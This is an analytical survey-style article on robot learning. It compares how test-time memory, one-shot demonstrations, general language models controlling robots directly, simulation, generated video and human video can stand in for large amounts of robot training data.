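Here ∇ gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, and *η* sets the size of the step in the opposite direction. The changing parameters act as a memory that spans more than four minutes. This helps when two stages of a task look alike, such as the open microwave before and after the popcorn goes in.

Several policies, including RoboTTT, trained on the same five to eight hours of recordings for each of three assembly tasks. RoboTTT's average score for partial completion was 79%, compared with 42% for GR00T N1.7 and 56% for GDN, a version of RoboTTT whose memory follows a simpler update rule. The comparison with GDN is the most informative because only the update rule differs. RoboTTT was also the only policy to finish the longest task, a five-minute assembly, but only in two of ten trials.

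Another of their experiments holds the data fixed even more strictly. The researchers recorded 100 attempts to build a toy car, with a person stepping in to correct the robot's mistakes. The usual method, DAgger, trains the policy on the corrections and discards the mistakes. It raised the scores of RoboTTT and GDN by 13% on average. When the policies also received the mistakes as context but still learned to copy only the corrections, the average gain was 33%. Training GR00T N1.7 to copy the mistakes as well brought no benefit.

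### Learning from one demonstration

A robot that could learn a task from one demonstration would weaken the case that robots need a large dataset for every new skill. *Robots Acquire Manipulation Skills in Seconds from a Single Human Video* traces the goal of building one to a proposal from 1994. Three systems made progress towards that goal in 2026. They learn in context, which means the model takes the demonstration as input and isn't retrained.

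| System | Demonstration | Tasks | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-1.5 | 3 to 12 seconds of movement | 10 short tasks, such as opening a jar | 59% success | 83% after brief training on about 50 demonstrations |
| Skild S1 | One video | Tasks absent from pretraining | 66% of steps | 9% of steps with a written instruction |
| RoboTTT | One human video | New arrangements of a circuit kit | 6 of 10 trials | 0 of 10 for GDN |

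All these figures come from the systems' developers. The GEN-1.5 figures are from Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, and the S1 figures are from Skild AI's *Introducing S1*.

Skild's 66% is the success rate per step, and people rescued the robot after each failure so that it could attempt the next step. A robot with an independent 66% chance at each of ten steps would finish the task without help less than 2% of the time. The actual rate of finishing whole tasks without help could be much higher, because real steps differ in difficulty and failures tend to cluster, but Skild does not report it.

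Skild's experiment is otherwise well controlled, because it trained two policies on the same data with the same computing power, and the only difference in design was whether a video or a sentence specified the task. But the video gives the robot information about the new task that a sentence leaves out, so the jump from 9% to 66% isn't due to better learning alone. Skild's other comparison is fairer in this respect because it trained the language-prompted policy on demonstrations of the new tasks. That policy needed about 380 demonstrations to match S1's performance with one, and with 2,000 it overtook S1 and reached 86%.

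### Better learning or earlier robot data

S1 had already trained on robot data, so the saving of 380 demonstrations is weaker support for the algorithm claim than it appears. With 100,000 hours of that data, prompting with a video worked much better on unfamiliar tasks than prompting with a sentence. With 1,000 hours, the video-prompted policy did worse on familiar tasks, at 43% against 53%. Video prompting evidently needed a great deal of robot data before it became the better method.

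GEN-1.5 fits the broad-knowledge claim more closely. Generalist says it never trained the model to learn from single demonstrations, and that the ability appeared during more than eight months of pretraining on recordings of physical work. The brief training that raised success to 83% changed the model's parameters by less than 0.15%. Generalist compares this adaptation to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows". Learning to learn counts as knowledge when the training procedure stays the same. By that rule, most of GEN-1.5's learning speed would come from earlier data, but Generalist also changed the architecture and algorithms along the way, so the procedure did not stay entirely the same.

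According to Robotics and Automation News (2026), Generalist's previous model, GEN-1, needed about an hour of robot data for each new task, whereas GEN-1.5 used five minutes. The success targets were different, though, since Generalist claimed 99% success for GEN-1 on certain tasks.

eWeek's *Watch Once, Learn Fast* links GEN-1.5 to an argument by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, that progress will come from agents that keep learning from the world and not from more human-made data. The link is weak. GEN-1.5 keeps a demonstration only while it fits in a 30-second memory, and even its predecessor had learned from over half a million hours of recordings of people.

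RoboTTT's one-video result also depends on earlier examples. Its developers had already trained it on 20 other arrangements of the same circuit kit, with 5 to 20 human videos of each, for a total of 100 to 400 videos of closely related tasks. GDN had the same training and never succeeded, so the update rule mattered too.

A general model does not necessarily benefit from a demonstration. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control a simulated robot directly and found that one demonstration brought no overall gain across 340 matched trials. Nie, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Teach and Grow*, instead had Astra turn a few demonstrations into a library of reusable skills, each with a check on whether it had worked. Their system succeeded on 99.9% of LIBERO trials without changing any model's parameters. But it also had separate tools for measuring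 positions and planning motion, and it completed some tasks without demonstrations, so its success rate doesn't measure how much the demonstrations contributed.

### How quickly people learn

People can often manage a new manual task after a few tries. Generalist opens its account of GEN-1.5 with this ability, and some researchers take it as proof that much better learning algorithms are possible. Byrnes, for example, points to the human cortex. But Amin and colleagues note that people also need repeated practice to master a skill, so a robot's 99% success rate isn't comparable to a person's third attempt.

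The main objection is that an adult already has a lot of experience. A twenty-year-old has been awake for about 13 years, which is slightly more than the 100,000 hours in Skild's largest comparison, and has spent nearly all of that time moving a body and seeing what happens. An adult who copies a new way of tying a knot is therefore more like S1 than like an untrained network, even though most of those hours didn't involve knots.

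People also inherit a nervous system shaped by evolution, but this part of the objection weakens the algorithm claim less. The human genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, or about 750 megabytes, while a backbone with 2 billion parameters usually takes up about 4 gigabytes. The genome has little room for detailed knowledge of particular objects, so evolution probably contributed mostly reflexes, a capable hand and a good way of learning. If so, the human brain is still evidence that a better algorithm exists. The size comparison is crude, however, because a short set of instructions can produce a complicated structure.

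Studies of infants could help separate inheritance from experience, because babies have an evolved nervous system but little practice. By their first birthday, most can pick up a crumb between finger and thumb. They have then been awake for about 4,000 hours, not much longer than the 3,500 hours in the open dataset ABC-130K. Head cameras and motion sensors could measure how many of those waking hours babies spend handling objects. But their muscles and brains are also growing during that time, so some of the improvement would have happened with less practice.

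Experiments with unfamiliar tools can make an adult's experience less useful. For example, researchers could give people pliers that open when squeezed and count the attempts they need to learn a task. Having beginners steer a robot arm through its cameras, with no sense of touch, would match the robot's situation more closely. If they still learned a new task in a few tries, neither human hands nor practice with them could fully explain how quickly people learn, though years of general experience with objects would still help.

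Generalist has tried something similar with a robot. It gave the robot five minutes of demonstrations of how to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush, then handed it a dustpan. The robot scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl. The company searched nearly 1.9 million scenes from its pretraining data and found nothing that closely resembled this. But it published the trial as an example, without a success rate or a comparison with people.

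## General language models controlling robots directly

A VLA needs demonstrations to learn how to move, however good its backbone is. In direct control, a general language model chooses the robot's motion targets, with no learned robot policy in between. Success at direct control counts against the domain-data claim only if the model has had no robot training. Most of the evidence concerns GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether Astra's training included robot data.

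### One move at a time

In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang and colleagues connected Astra to a simulated robot with two arms. Each trial starts with an instruction and a description of the robot, including the height of the table and the reach of the arms. A program then repeats four steps:

1. It sends the model colour images from three cameras, one on the robot's head and one on each wrist, with the current position, tilt and gripper opening of each arm. The model gets no depth measurements or object positions, so it has to estimate distances from the images.
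2. The model names a target pose, meaning where a gripper should go, how it should tilt and how far it should open. It can set any of 14 numbers, seven for each arm, and it adds a short note about the move.
3. Fixed software, with no learned parts, works out joint angles that put the gripper there and plans a path. If the arm can't reach the target, the software returns an error and nothing moves.
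4. The arm follows the path, the cameras take new images, and the program reports how far the gripper ended up from the target.

The model can make at most 100 calls in a trial. It keeps the text of every earlier step but only the last two sets of images.

In one test of this loop, Zhang and colleagues reversed the coordinate axes without disclosing the change, so Astra had to use the opposite sign for every position. Four calls into a trial that involved picking up scissors, the gripper was near the wrong edge of the table, and Astra wrote in its next note that it had forward and back reversed. It later closed the gripper on the scissors, lifted them a few millimetres to check its hold, and finished on the nineteenth call. Astra succeeded in four of eight trials with reversed axes, compared with all eight under normal conditions. The permitted range of coordinates provided a clue, but Astra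 still had to correct its movements without any change to its parameters.

### The RoboDojo results

RoboDojo is a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks, from folding clothes to inserting a key. Astra succeeded in 22.48% of 2,100 trials, 50 for each task. The best of the 40 robot policies then on the public leaderboard, DM0.5, succeeded 19.34% of the time. The older GPT-5.5 had a success rate of 0.88%, and DeepSeek-Flash had 1.92% in a shorter test of 420 trials. All three language models used the same fixed software interface, so the interface can't explain Astra's result.

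Astra's lead over DM0.5 depends on the mix of tasks. RoboDojo divides them into five types and gives each type equal weight.

| Type of task | Astra | DM0.5 | Best robot policy on that type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% | 4.4% |
| Generalisation to varied scenes | 30.5% | 11.0% | 17.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 47.4% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% | 32.3% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 20.4% |

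Without the open-ended tasks, DM0.5 would lead 23.7% to 20.4%. The differences are larger on individual tasks. Astra pushed a T-shaped block into place in 60% of trials, while no robot policy managed more than 1%. In a mahjong task, the best policy succeeded 90% of the time and Astra never did, although it picked out the correct tile in at least one trial. In another task, Astra knocked over a tower of blocks while reaching for the next one.

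The interface may partly explain these failures, which look like a lack of physical skill. The model can only name places for the gripper to stop, so tasks that need steady pressure or a quick reaction may be impossible for any model controlling the robot this way. The missing depth measurements would also reduce precision. The 4.0% is therefore weak evidence about what Astra knows.

The comparison with robot policies was also unequal. For each task, Astra received a written recipe from RoboDojo's wiki that described the task and listed what earned partial credit. For picking up an object, the recipe specified a lift of at least 10 cm. The robot policies' leaderboard scores came from runs without this text. The recipes aren't enough on their own, since GPT-5.5 had them too, but they may have helped Astra a great deal because it could act on them. Running Astra without them would show how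 much they helped. The policies had a different advantage. The policy *π*₀.₅, for one, had trained on demonstrations of RoboDojo tasks.

In Zhang and colleagues' 340 matched trials of one-shot demonstrations, Astra succeeded 22.9% of the time with no demonstration, 17.9% with images and arm positions from a successful attempt, and 12.9% with a written account of one. On the 15 tasks it had never completed in those trials, Astra succeeded in two of 150 attempts when given the images. These results fit the domain-data claim if a single example can't convey the missing skill, and the algorithm claim if Astra makes poor use of examples.

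It may also be an effect of the format. Each demonstration showed a different arrangement of the objects, so Astra may have copied positions that no longer applied. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used a different interface and found that Astra could learn simple handling strategies from demonstrations.

### Combining Astra with a robot policy

The robotics company Galbot compared GPT-6 Astra, the policy *π*₀.₅ and a combination of the two, and reported that the best choice depended on the task (Galbot Team, *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, 2026).

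| Test | Astra alone | *π*₀.₅ alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboLab, ten tasks, success rate | 98% | 36% | 92% |
| RoboDojo, ten tasks, success rate | 26% | 16% | 48% |
| Robot hands with fingers, ten tasks, partial-completion score | 16.6 | 44.2 | 61.6 |

Each figure comes from 50 trials, except the 16%, which Galbot calculated from published results. The RoboLab tasks mostly involve picking up objects with one arm and placing them elsewhere. *π*₀.₅ had no training on them, and Astra could work out the moves from the images. *π*₀.₅ was trained on 100 demonstrations of each task with fingered hands. On those tasks, Astra often failed even to grasp the object, because closing all the fingers at once pushed it away.

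In the combined system, *π*₀.₅ proposes a stretch of movement, and Astra either accepts the first part of it or substitutes a short correction. *π*₀.₅ supplied about 86% of the movement steps on RoboDojo and 88% with the fingered hands. Astra's corrections mostly dealt with missed grasps, dropped objects and failed placements. On the mug-hanging task, Astra alone scored 4, *π*₀.₅ alone scored 62, and the combination scored 82.

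The results with fingered hands are hard to explain with a single bottleneck. The 1,000 demonstrations supplied movements that Astra could not produce, and Astra supplied corrections that the demonstrations had not taught *π*₀.₅. The RoboDojo gain is probably larger than it would be on a random set of tasks, because Galbot chose mostly tasks on which *π*₀.₅ did badly. Adding a policy can also lower performance. On sorting objects by type, Astra scored 100 alone and 71 with the policy.

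Zhou and colleagues tested movement more directly. They used objects from LIBERO to design tasks with simple instructions but difficult motions, such as moving and turning an object at the same time or lining it up exactly. Astra succeeded in 11.1% of trials. Through the same interface, it reached 76.0% on RoboTwin 2.0, an established set of handling tasks, so it could move a robot but had trouble with these particular motions.

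### Delay, cost and damage

Most of these simulations pause while the model generates its next command. In one test, Galbot had Astra plan a simulated robot's walk over an obstacle course. Thirty seconds of motion took 250 calls, averaging 39.86 seconds each, so the simulation was paused for about 2 hours and 46 minutes. None of five attempts reached the goal. A walking robot can't stop mid-stride to wait for a command, but an arm above a table can, as Apple's did in its trials with Claude Opus 5.5.

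Direct control is also expensive. Galbot's 50 RoboDojo trials with Astra alone used 1.132 billion tokens, or about 23 million per trial. The combined system used a little over half as many. Most of these tokens are probably earlier text that the model rereads at each step, which costs less than new input. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced Astra's successor and a 60% cut in the price of such repeated input, to $0.40 per million tokens. Even if every token qualified for that price, a trial using 23 million tokens would cost about $9.

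One way to avoid the delay is to have the model write a control program in advance. Zhang and colleagues asked Astra to do this for two simulated hands at a piano. The program sent commands 20 times a second, and Astra revised it using feedback on which keys had sounded. A perfect performance scored 1, and wrong or missing notes lowered the score. After 33 attempts, the program played a two-handed "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" with a score of 0.90, about the same as a controller trained by reinforcement learning. An excerpt from a Chopin nocturne reached only 0.60 after 150 attempts. Astra could therefore learn a simple physical skill in a few dozen attempts, but it practised in a simulator and received feedback on every note.

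On physical robots, the results range from very good to dangerous. Zhang and colleagues stopped their official hardware test because Astra repeatedly made unsafe movements and damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt. Of the 33 trials they kept records of, one was a complete success, at stacking bowls. Zhou and colleagues found that Astra could reliably pick up and place objects but succeeded in only 40% of their physical trials overall. The publication Understanding Robots reports a much better result from Robocurve, an independent evaluator. Success at putting a block in a bowl rose from 5% with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 95% with Astra. Apple's trials also involved simple tabletop tasks, so these results don't contradict one another.

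### OpenAI reorganises its robotics work

Astra was only "briefly" the top-rated model on RoboDojo, according to Understanding Robots, but general models have continued to do well in simulation. Infobae's *OpenAI disolvió su equipo de robótica* (2026), citing a Fortune report, says that an agent built on Astra completed 74.8% of handling tasks in an NVIDIA study, compared with 51% for the best specialised robot model on the same benchmark. An agent may include tools besides the language model, so the 74.8% may not measure Astra's direct control alone.

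In November, OpenAI dissolved its separate robotics team. The researchers joined the main research group, and the applied and hardware teams moved to the product organisation. A spokeswoman told Fortune that OpenAI's researchers had expected at the start of the year to build on models like Sora, its video generator, because generating realistic video requires some understanding of the physical world. They changed their minds when they found that general models such as Astra could be applied directly to robots.

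OpenAI closed an earlier robotics team in 2020 because robotics lacked the plentiful data that had accompanied enormous progress in other areas of AI, co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team* (2021). The company now appears to believe that general training can make up for much of that shortage.

The reorganisation is weak evidence that it can. OpenAI knows what went into Astra, so its judgement is better informed than an outsider's, but it was also cutting costs and had told staff to drop "side quests". It has not given up on robots of its own. Ryan notes in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models* that chief executive Sam Altman reportedly wants to show a humanoid in public in 2027.

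Robotics companies doubt that general models will replace theirs, as one would expect. Tedrake, who now also runs Walden Robotics, told Fortune that these companies' robots work in real places and produce data that AI laboratories lack. Galbot's results with fingered hands partly support him, because a policy with only 100 demonstrations per task did much better than Astra alone.

### What Astra learned from

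The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. OpenAI left the box for other kinds of data unticked, so it apparently did not treat robot commands as a separate category. Robot data could still fall under the boxes it did tick, since movements written as numbers, as in RT-2, would count as text, and a recording from a robot's wrist camera is video.

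OpenAI also used private datasets from other companies, data that its vendors made to order, and synthetic data for fields where specialised examples are scarce, but it does not list those fields. In the data section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI says only that it used "diverse datasets". It therefore neither mentions nor rules out robot recordings, robot simulations and 3D models in these descriptions. The million hours of video may matter less than they seem to, since OpenAI used such material partly as captions and transcripts.

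OpenAI had some robot data. Gizmochina describes a laboratory that the company opened in San Francisco in February 2025, where about 100 people steered robot arms through household tasks and work continued around the clock. If each person recorded four hours a day, which is a guess, on 250 days a year, the laboratory would produce 100,000 hours a year, over three times the total from the Beijing training base. A laboratory of this size could plausibly have built one of the largest collections of robot recordings in the world. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI used any of its robot data to train Astra.

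Astra's training data could also have included material about the benchmark. OpenAI's web crawl for Astra ended around May 2026, before the RoboDojo paper appeared in July, but the company collected other training data until 6 August. Zhang and colleagues say they could not rule out such contamination.

### Why did Astra do so much better than GPT-5.5?

We can't tell whether better reasoning, broader knowledge or hidden domain data raised the success rate from 0.88% to 22.48%, because we don't know the training data and too much else changed between the two models. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, which used more than 100,000 GPUs and was the first that other models played a significant part in supervising.

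Skills from other fields are a plausible source of the improvement in robot control. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 95.9% for Astra on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, compared with 83.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can locate items on a computer screen, Astra scored 92.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 76.9%. Designing a part, finding a button and controlling a robot directly all require a model to turn what it sees or imagines into exact positions. If training on design and screen use improved robot control, the improvement supports the broad-knowledge claim. But a better learning method could have improved all three.

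Astra's strengths are slight evidence that it wasn't trained on a large amount of undisclosed robot data. Recordings of people steering robot arms should mostly teach movement and contact, but Astra is better at working out what an instruction calls for. However, the slow interface could be hiding skill at movement. Understanding Robots says Astra has also done things that were almost certainly not in its training data, and mentions a robot slicing cucumbers among the public demonstrations. But a model can learn to handle a gripper from recordings of other tasks, so success at a new task doesn't rule out robot training.

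Anthropic's progress is somewhat stronger evidence that the ability isn't specific to OpenAI. In Anthropic's July tests, Claude Mythos Preview was the best general model at direct control, but it succeeded in only 5.5% of LIBERO trials. Claude Opus 5 could later put a block in a bowl covered with paper, though it took seven minutes, and Opus 5.5 then did well in Apple's trials. OpenAI and Anthropic reached similar results within a few months, which would be less surprising if the cause were something both were already improving, such as visual reasoning. But both may have added robot data.

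A model that fails at direct control may still have useful knowledge. DeepSeek-Flash succeeded in 1.92% of its RoboDojo trials, yet a DeepSeek Flash model was the strongest backbone in most of ScaleVLA's tests. GPT-5.5 might likewise have had much of Astra's knowledge about objects but been unable to turn it into coordinates.

Testing GPT-5.6 Sol on RoboDojo would show whether the ability arrived all at once with Astra or had begun to appear one release earlier. OpenAI could also narrow the question by saying whether it trained Astra on the San Francisco recordings. If it did, measuring their contribution would require training a comparable model without them.

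## Simulation, generated data and human video in place of robot experience

A robot policy can also learn in a simulator, a program that calculates how a virtual robot and the objects around it move. A virtual robot can fall over a million times without breaking, and nobody has to steer it. Some researchers instead replace robot recordings with AI-generated videos or videos of people using their hands.

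### Learning to walk in simulation

At each time step, the simulator combines the robot's current state *x*ₜ, such as its joint angles and speeds, with the policy's command *u*ₜ and calculates the next state. Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, a set of course notes, writes this as

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₜ, *u*ₜ, *e*)

where *e* stands for properties such as mass and friction. The function *f* only approximates how a physical robot moves. The mismatch causes the sim-to-real gap, the loss of performance when a policy trained in simulation runs on a physical robot.

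Training the policy by reinforcement learning requires a reward. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues rewarded two models of humanoid for walking at the commanded speed and direction, and penalised leaning, crossed feet and abrupt changes in the policy's commands. An attempt ended if anything except a foot touched the ground. Thousands of virtual robots practised in parallel, and the policy learned to walk in 15 minutes on one gaming graphics card.

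To narrow the sim-to-real gap, developers use domain randomisation, which gives each virtual robot different values of *e*. *Learning a Vision-Based Footstep Planner for Hierarchical Walking Control* (2025) lists ranges for one robot of 0.3 to 1.1 for friction and 0.6 to 1.4 times the nominal value for the mass of each body part. A policy that earns a high average reward across such ranges can't depend on one exact value. If the real floor has a friction coefficient of 0.5, the policy has already trained on similar floors, even if nobody has measured this one. Developers can also vary appearance. In *VLK* (2026), a humanoid succeeded in 41% of simulated walking trials with altered lighting and camera positions. Training with varied lighting raised this to 87%, and varying the camera as well raised it to 90%.

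Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training a walking policy on thousands of virtual robots, which gathered years of experience in a few hours. The company then ran the same network on ten physical robots without adjusting it. Figure gives no success rate, and Seo and colleagues show their physical robots in videos but don't score their performance. Industry practice is better evidence, since Understanding AI reports that practically every company making a humanoid now trains it to walk this way. But in TWIML AI's *Intelligent Robots in 2026* (2026), Nikita Rudin, who runs Flexion Robotics, argues that walking is far from solved and that adding cameras makes the transfer to physical robots much harder.

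Developers also need some trials on hardware to find out what the simulation missed. *HuMBLE* (2026) describes a humanoid whose stiff ankles worked well in simulation but made it stumble on real floors. To fix this, its developers roughened the simulated ground. They needed to discover that the ankles were too stiff, but did not need thousands of recordings of stumbles.

### A robot hand trained without real practice

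Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues on OpenAI's first robotics team applied the same approach to handling objects in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). They trained a policy for a five-fingered hand on about 13,000 years of simulated practice, and the physical hand solved a Rubik's cube. Standard software chose the moves, so the policy only had to carry them out.

The team measured the sim-to-real gap on an easier task, turning a block to one requested orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, ran out of time or completed 50 turns.

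| How the team set the random ranges | Average turns in simulation | Average turns on the physical hand |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, 14 days of training | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatically, 14 days of training | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatically, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The automatic method starts without randomisation and widens the ranges as the policy improves. All three policies did well in simulation, so simulated performance was a poor predictor of which would work on the physical hand. The physical averages come from only ten trials each, but the differences are large. Manually set ranges could also go out of date. A policy from an earlier project had averaged 18.8 turns, but its average fell to 4.0 when the team reran it after modifying the hand and the simulator.

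Vision depended even more on randomisation. Randomisation reduced the network's error in estimating the cube's orientation from 129° to 7.8° with real cameras, though it raised the error in simulation from 4° to 6.5°.

The control policy had a memory, and Akkaya and colleagues found signs that it adapted to the physical hand while controlling it. It had apparently learned to adjust to a new hand by practising on many slightly different virtual ones. This resembles the meta-learning that Branwen emphasises in language models.

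### Why pegs and towels are harder than floors

Brian Machado, who runs the company Bracket Bot, says walking is easy to simulate because "the floor doesn't do anything". Understanding AI's *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* contrasts walking with hammering, where the result depends on forces and friction between the hammer and the hand.

The same error in simulated friction can be harmless in one task and cause failure in another. Suppose a walking robot never pushes sideways against the floor with more than 0.2 times the force pressing its foot down. Its feet won't slip as long as the friction coefficient is above 0.2. If the simulator assumes 0.8 and the real value is 0.6, the feet don't slip in either case and the robot moves the same way. The policy can also correct the robot's balance often, 50 times a second in *Walk the PLANC* (2026), so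 it can make up for a badly placed foot on the next step.

When a robot pushes a peg 20 mm wide into a tight hole, the peg can tilt until it touches both walls. It can then wedge if its depth in the hole is less than the friction coefficient times its width, which is 6 mm for a coefficient of 0.3 and 10 mm for 0.5. A policy trained in simulation with a coefficient of 0.3 might learn to push hard at 8 mm, which could jam a real peg if the true value were 0.5. The same error of 0.2 doesn't affect walking, because the feet never come close to slipping, but it matters for insertion because the peg always has to pass through the depths at which it can wedge.

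Errors in position have a similar effect. A floor 0.1 mm higher than expected makes no difference to a walking robot, but the same error is five times the clearance of a peg that fits its hole to within 0.02 mm.

With cloth, a mistake also changes the starting point for the next move. Suppose simulator errors shift a towel's edge another 1 mm out of place with every move. If the policy removes half of the existing error each time, the total never exceeds 2 mm. If each move instead enlarges the existing error by a fifth, as when a small crease grows into a fold, the total reaches 26 mm after ten moves. Cloth also takes far more numbers to describe. The position and orientation of a rigid box take six, whereas a half-metre square towel, simulated as points 1 cm apart, takes 7,803.

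Nobody knows how accurate a simulator needs to be, according to argmin's *Reticulating Splines*, a post from a lecture course on control. The post describes a study of autonomous driving in which a crude model worked as well as a more accurate one. Researchers generally expect a simple model to suffice when the controller can act quickly and has enough control over the system. This fits the difference between walking and handling cloth, since a robot moves its own legs directly but can move the far corner of a towel only by pulling on the rest.

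### Measuring the gap in manipulation

Recent results vary widely, and some show no loss in success rate from simulation to a real robot. In *Do Rigid-Body Simulators Dream of Soft Robots?* (2026), a flexible arm trained in simulation succeeded in 73% of simulated trials both at grasping objects and at operating a switch. In real trials, it succeeded in 16 of 21 attempts at grasping and 18 of 23 at operating the switch. The developers attribute the remaining failures to the demonstrations and the policy, because the two tasks had nearly the same success rate despite testing different parts of the simulator.

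In *HANDFUL* (2026), nine grasping policies for a robot hand averaged 94.7% success in simulation, with little difference between them, but their success on the real hand varied greatly. Grasps with more stable contact tended to transfer better. This fits the friction example, since a stable grasp is further from slipping.

A simulator can also be wrong about forces and still be useful for comparing policies. *Tacinf* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.998 between simulated and real success rates for a set of policies, most of which used touch, although the gripping forces measured in simulation differed from the real ones.

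The Allen Institute for AI trained a policy on 5,704 hours of simulated handling in 94,200 different environments, according to Understanding AI. The robot could then do simple real-world tasks such as putting an apple on a plate. Its developers left out cloth, rope, food and insertion, which they considered open problems.

Insertion has since transferred well in a narrow setting. In *InsertAnything*, Ma, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained policies entirely in simulation, and these could insert real pegs with a clearance of 0.02 mm. One policy, trained only on a simulated hexagonal peg, succeeded in 95% of trials across eight real insertion tasks that were not in its training. It uses force sensors in the fingertips. When the peg presses against the rim, the forces change and the policy shifts the peg until it lines up with the hole. During training, the policy earned little reward for moving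 down before the peg was aligned, which discouraged pushing too early.

The robot was already holding the peg, and people had guided the arm by hand to record where the hole was, so the 95% covers only the last stage of the job. Even so, the clearance was 200 times smaller than the 4 mm gap in Xu and colleagues' work. They estimated that a camera-guided policy needed over 7,000 demonstrations to succeed half the time with that gap. The two set-ups differ too much for an exact comparison, but touch, a known target and simulated practice can evidently replace many demonstrations.

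The learning method also affects how well a policy transfers. *ConCent* (2026) recorded one demonstration with a toy shape sorter and adjusted the simulated contact to match it. After practice in this simulation, the real robot succeeded in 80% of 20 trials when the reward was based on the sequence of contacts, and in 50% when it was based on the peg's position. With so few trials, chance may explain part of the difference. People are still much better at insertion. In *Beyond Binary* (2026), they were faster and succeeded more often than the best policy trained in simulation.

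### Mixing simulated and real demonstrations

If a simulation is only roughly right, developers can train on simulated and real demonstrations together. *HyperSim* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Each training example comes from simulation with probability *α* and from a real robot otherwise, so on average the policy minimises

*αL*ₛ + (1 − *α*)*L*ᵣ

where *L*ₛ is its prediction error on simulated examples and *L*ᵣ its error on real ones. Developers choose *α* separately from the sizes of the datasets, which lets them give a few real recordings extra weight. With 10,000 simulated demonstrations, 20 real ones and an *α* of 0.99, for instance, the program would draw each real demonstration about five times as often as each simulated one.

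*Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025) reports that adding simulated data improved performance on physical robots by an average of 38%. In a cup-moving task, the best training mix was 99% simulated, and the robot succeeded 95% of the time. Raising the simulated share to 99.5% and 99.9% reduced success to as little as 60%. Performance also fell with fewer simulated demonstrations or when the simulated camera was not aligned with the real one. This supports a limited version of the domain-data claim, that real recordings contain something the simulator lacks but a small number of them is enough to supply it.

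### Videos from world models

Somebody has to model each object before a physics simulator can use it. A world model instead learns from video to predict what will happen next. NVIDIA's DreamGen (2025) used a video-generating world model to produce robot data. Its developers fine-tuned the model on recordings of their robot, then gave it a picture of a scene and an instruction, and it generated a video of the robot doing the task. The videos didn't include the robot's commands, so a separate inverse dynamics model inferred them. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* defines inverse dynamics as inferring which action would lead from one observation to a later one. The policy then trained on the videos and inferred commands as if they were demonstrations. A humanoid learned 22 new behaviours this way, although the teleoperated recordings showed only picking up and placing objects.

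A newer NVIDIA system, DreamZero, generates video and commands together and discards the video when it controls the robot. Yuke Zhu of NVIDIA and the University of Texas at Austin presented it in June 2026. Chen (2026), in *UT Austin朱玉可：人形机器人的数据困局怎么破？*, says generated trajectories were almost as useful for training as real ones, but the accompanying transcript of Zhu's talk contains no measurement of this.

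A robot may fail at a task even when its model generates a plausible video of it. In *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the original system generated video predictions but almost never turned them into successful actions on unfamiliar tasks. When a separate inverse dynamics model converted the same predictions into actions, the robot succeeded 47% of the time. The video model evidently contained useful knowledge that the original system could not translate into movement.

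World models can also serve as simulators. The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training* describes one that learned from 44,000 hours of first-person human video, with no equations of motion written by engineers. After further training on a particular robot, it takes motor commands and generates ten frames of video a second, so developers can test a policy inside it. But video records forces only indirectly, so two films of a hand holding an egg can look the same even if one hand is squeezing much harder.

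### From a person's hand to a gripper

Other projects train policies directly on first-person video. NVIDIA's EgoScale tracks the wrist and fingers in three dimensions and treats the person as another kind of robot. For a robot hand, software can convert the tracked finger positions into joint angles. For a two-fingered gripper, a common method is to place the gripper midway between the tips of the thumb and index finger and set its opening to the distance between them. This mapping leaves out grip strength and the movements of the other three fingers.

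EgoScale first learns to predict hand movements from human video, then trains on matched human and robot data, and finally on a small amount of data from the robot it will control. Zhu said that less than 1% of the training data came from robots, and that performance rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the video from 1,000 hours to 20,000. If the trend continued, repeating the total gain over that range would require increasing the video to 400,000 hours, about as much human video as NVIDIA used for GR00T 2.

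Such recordings can be cheap. ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck* reports that the Chinese company Maniformer pays people about $12 per usable hour for recordings made with handheld grippers. At that price, 20,000 hours would cost $240,000.

### Rebuilding real scenes for practice

The robotics researcher Kyle Vedder, in his November 2026 essay *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects simulation to be most useful after a policy has learned by imitation. He argues that robotics will follow the path of language models. Those models first learned to imitate huge amounts of text, which left them prone to confident mistakes, and became more reliable when developers let them attempt problems and rewarded correct results. Vedder thinks robots have the same reliability problem, and that people can't keep correcting them on every new task. He is highly confident that the solution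 will be "Real to (Traditional) Sim to Real", in which developers rebuild a real scene in a physics simulator, let the policy practise there and return it to the robot.

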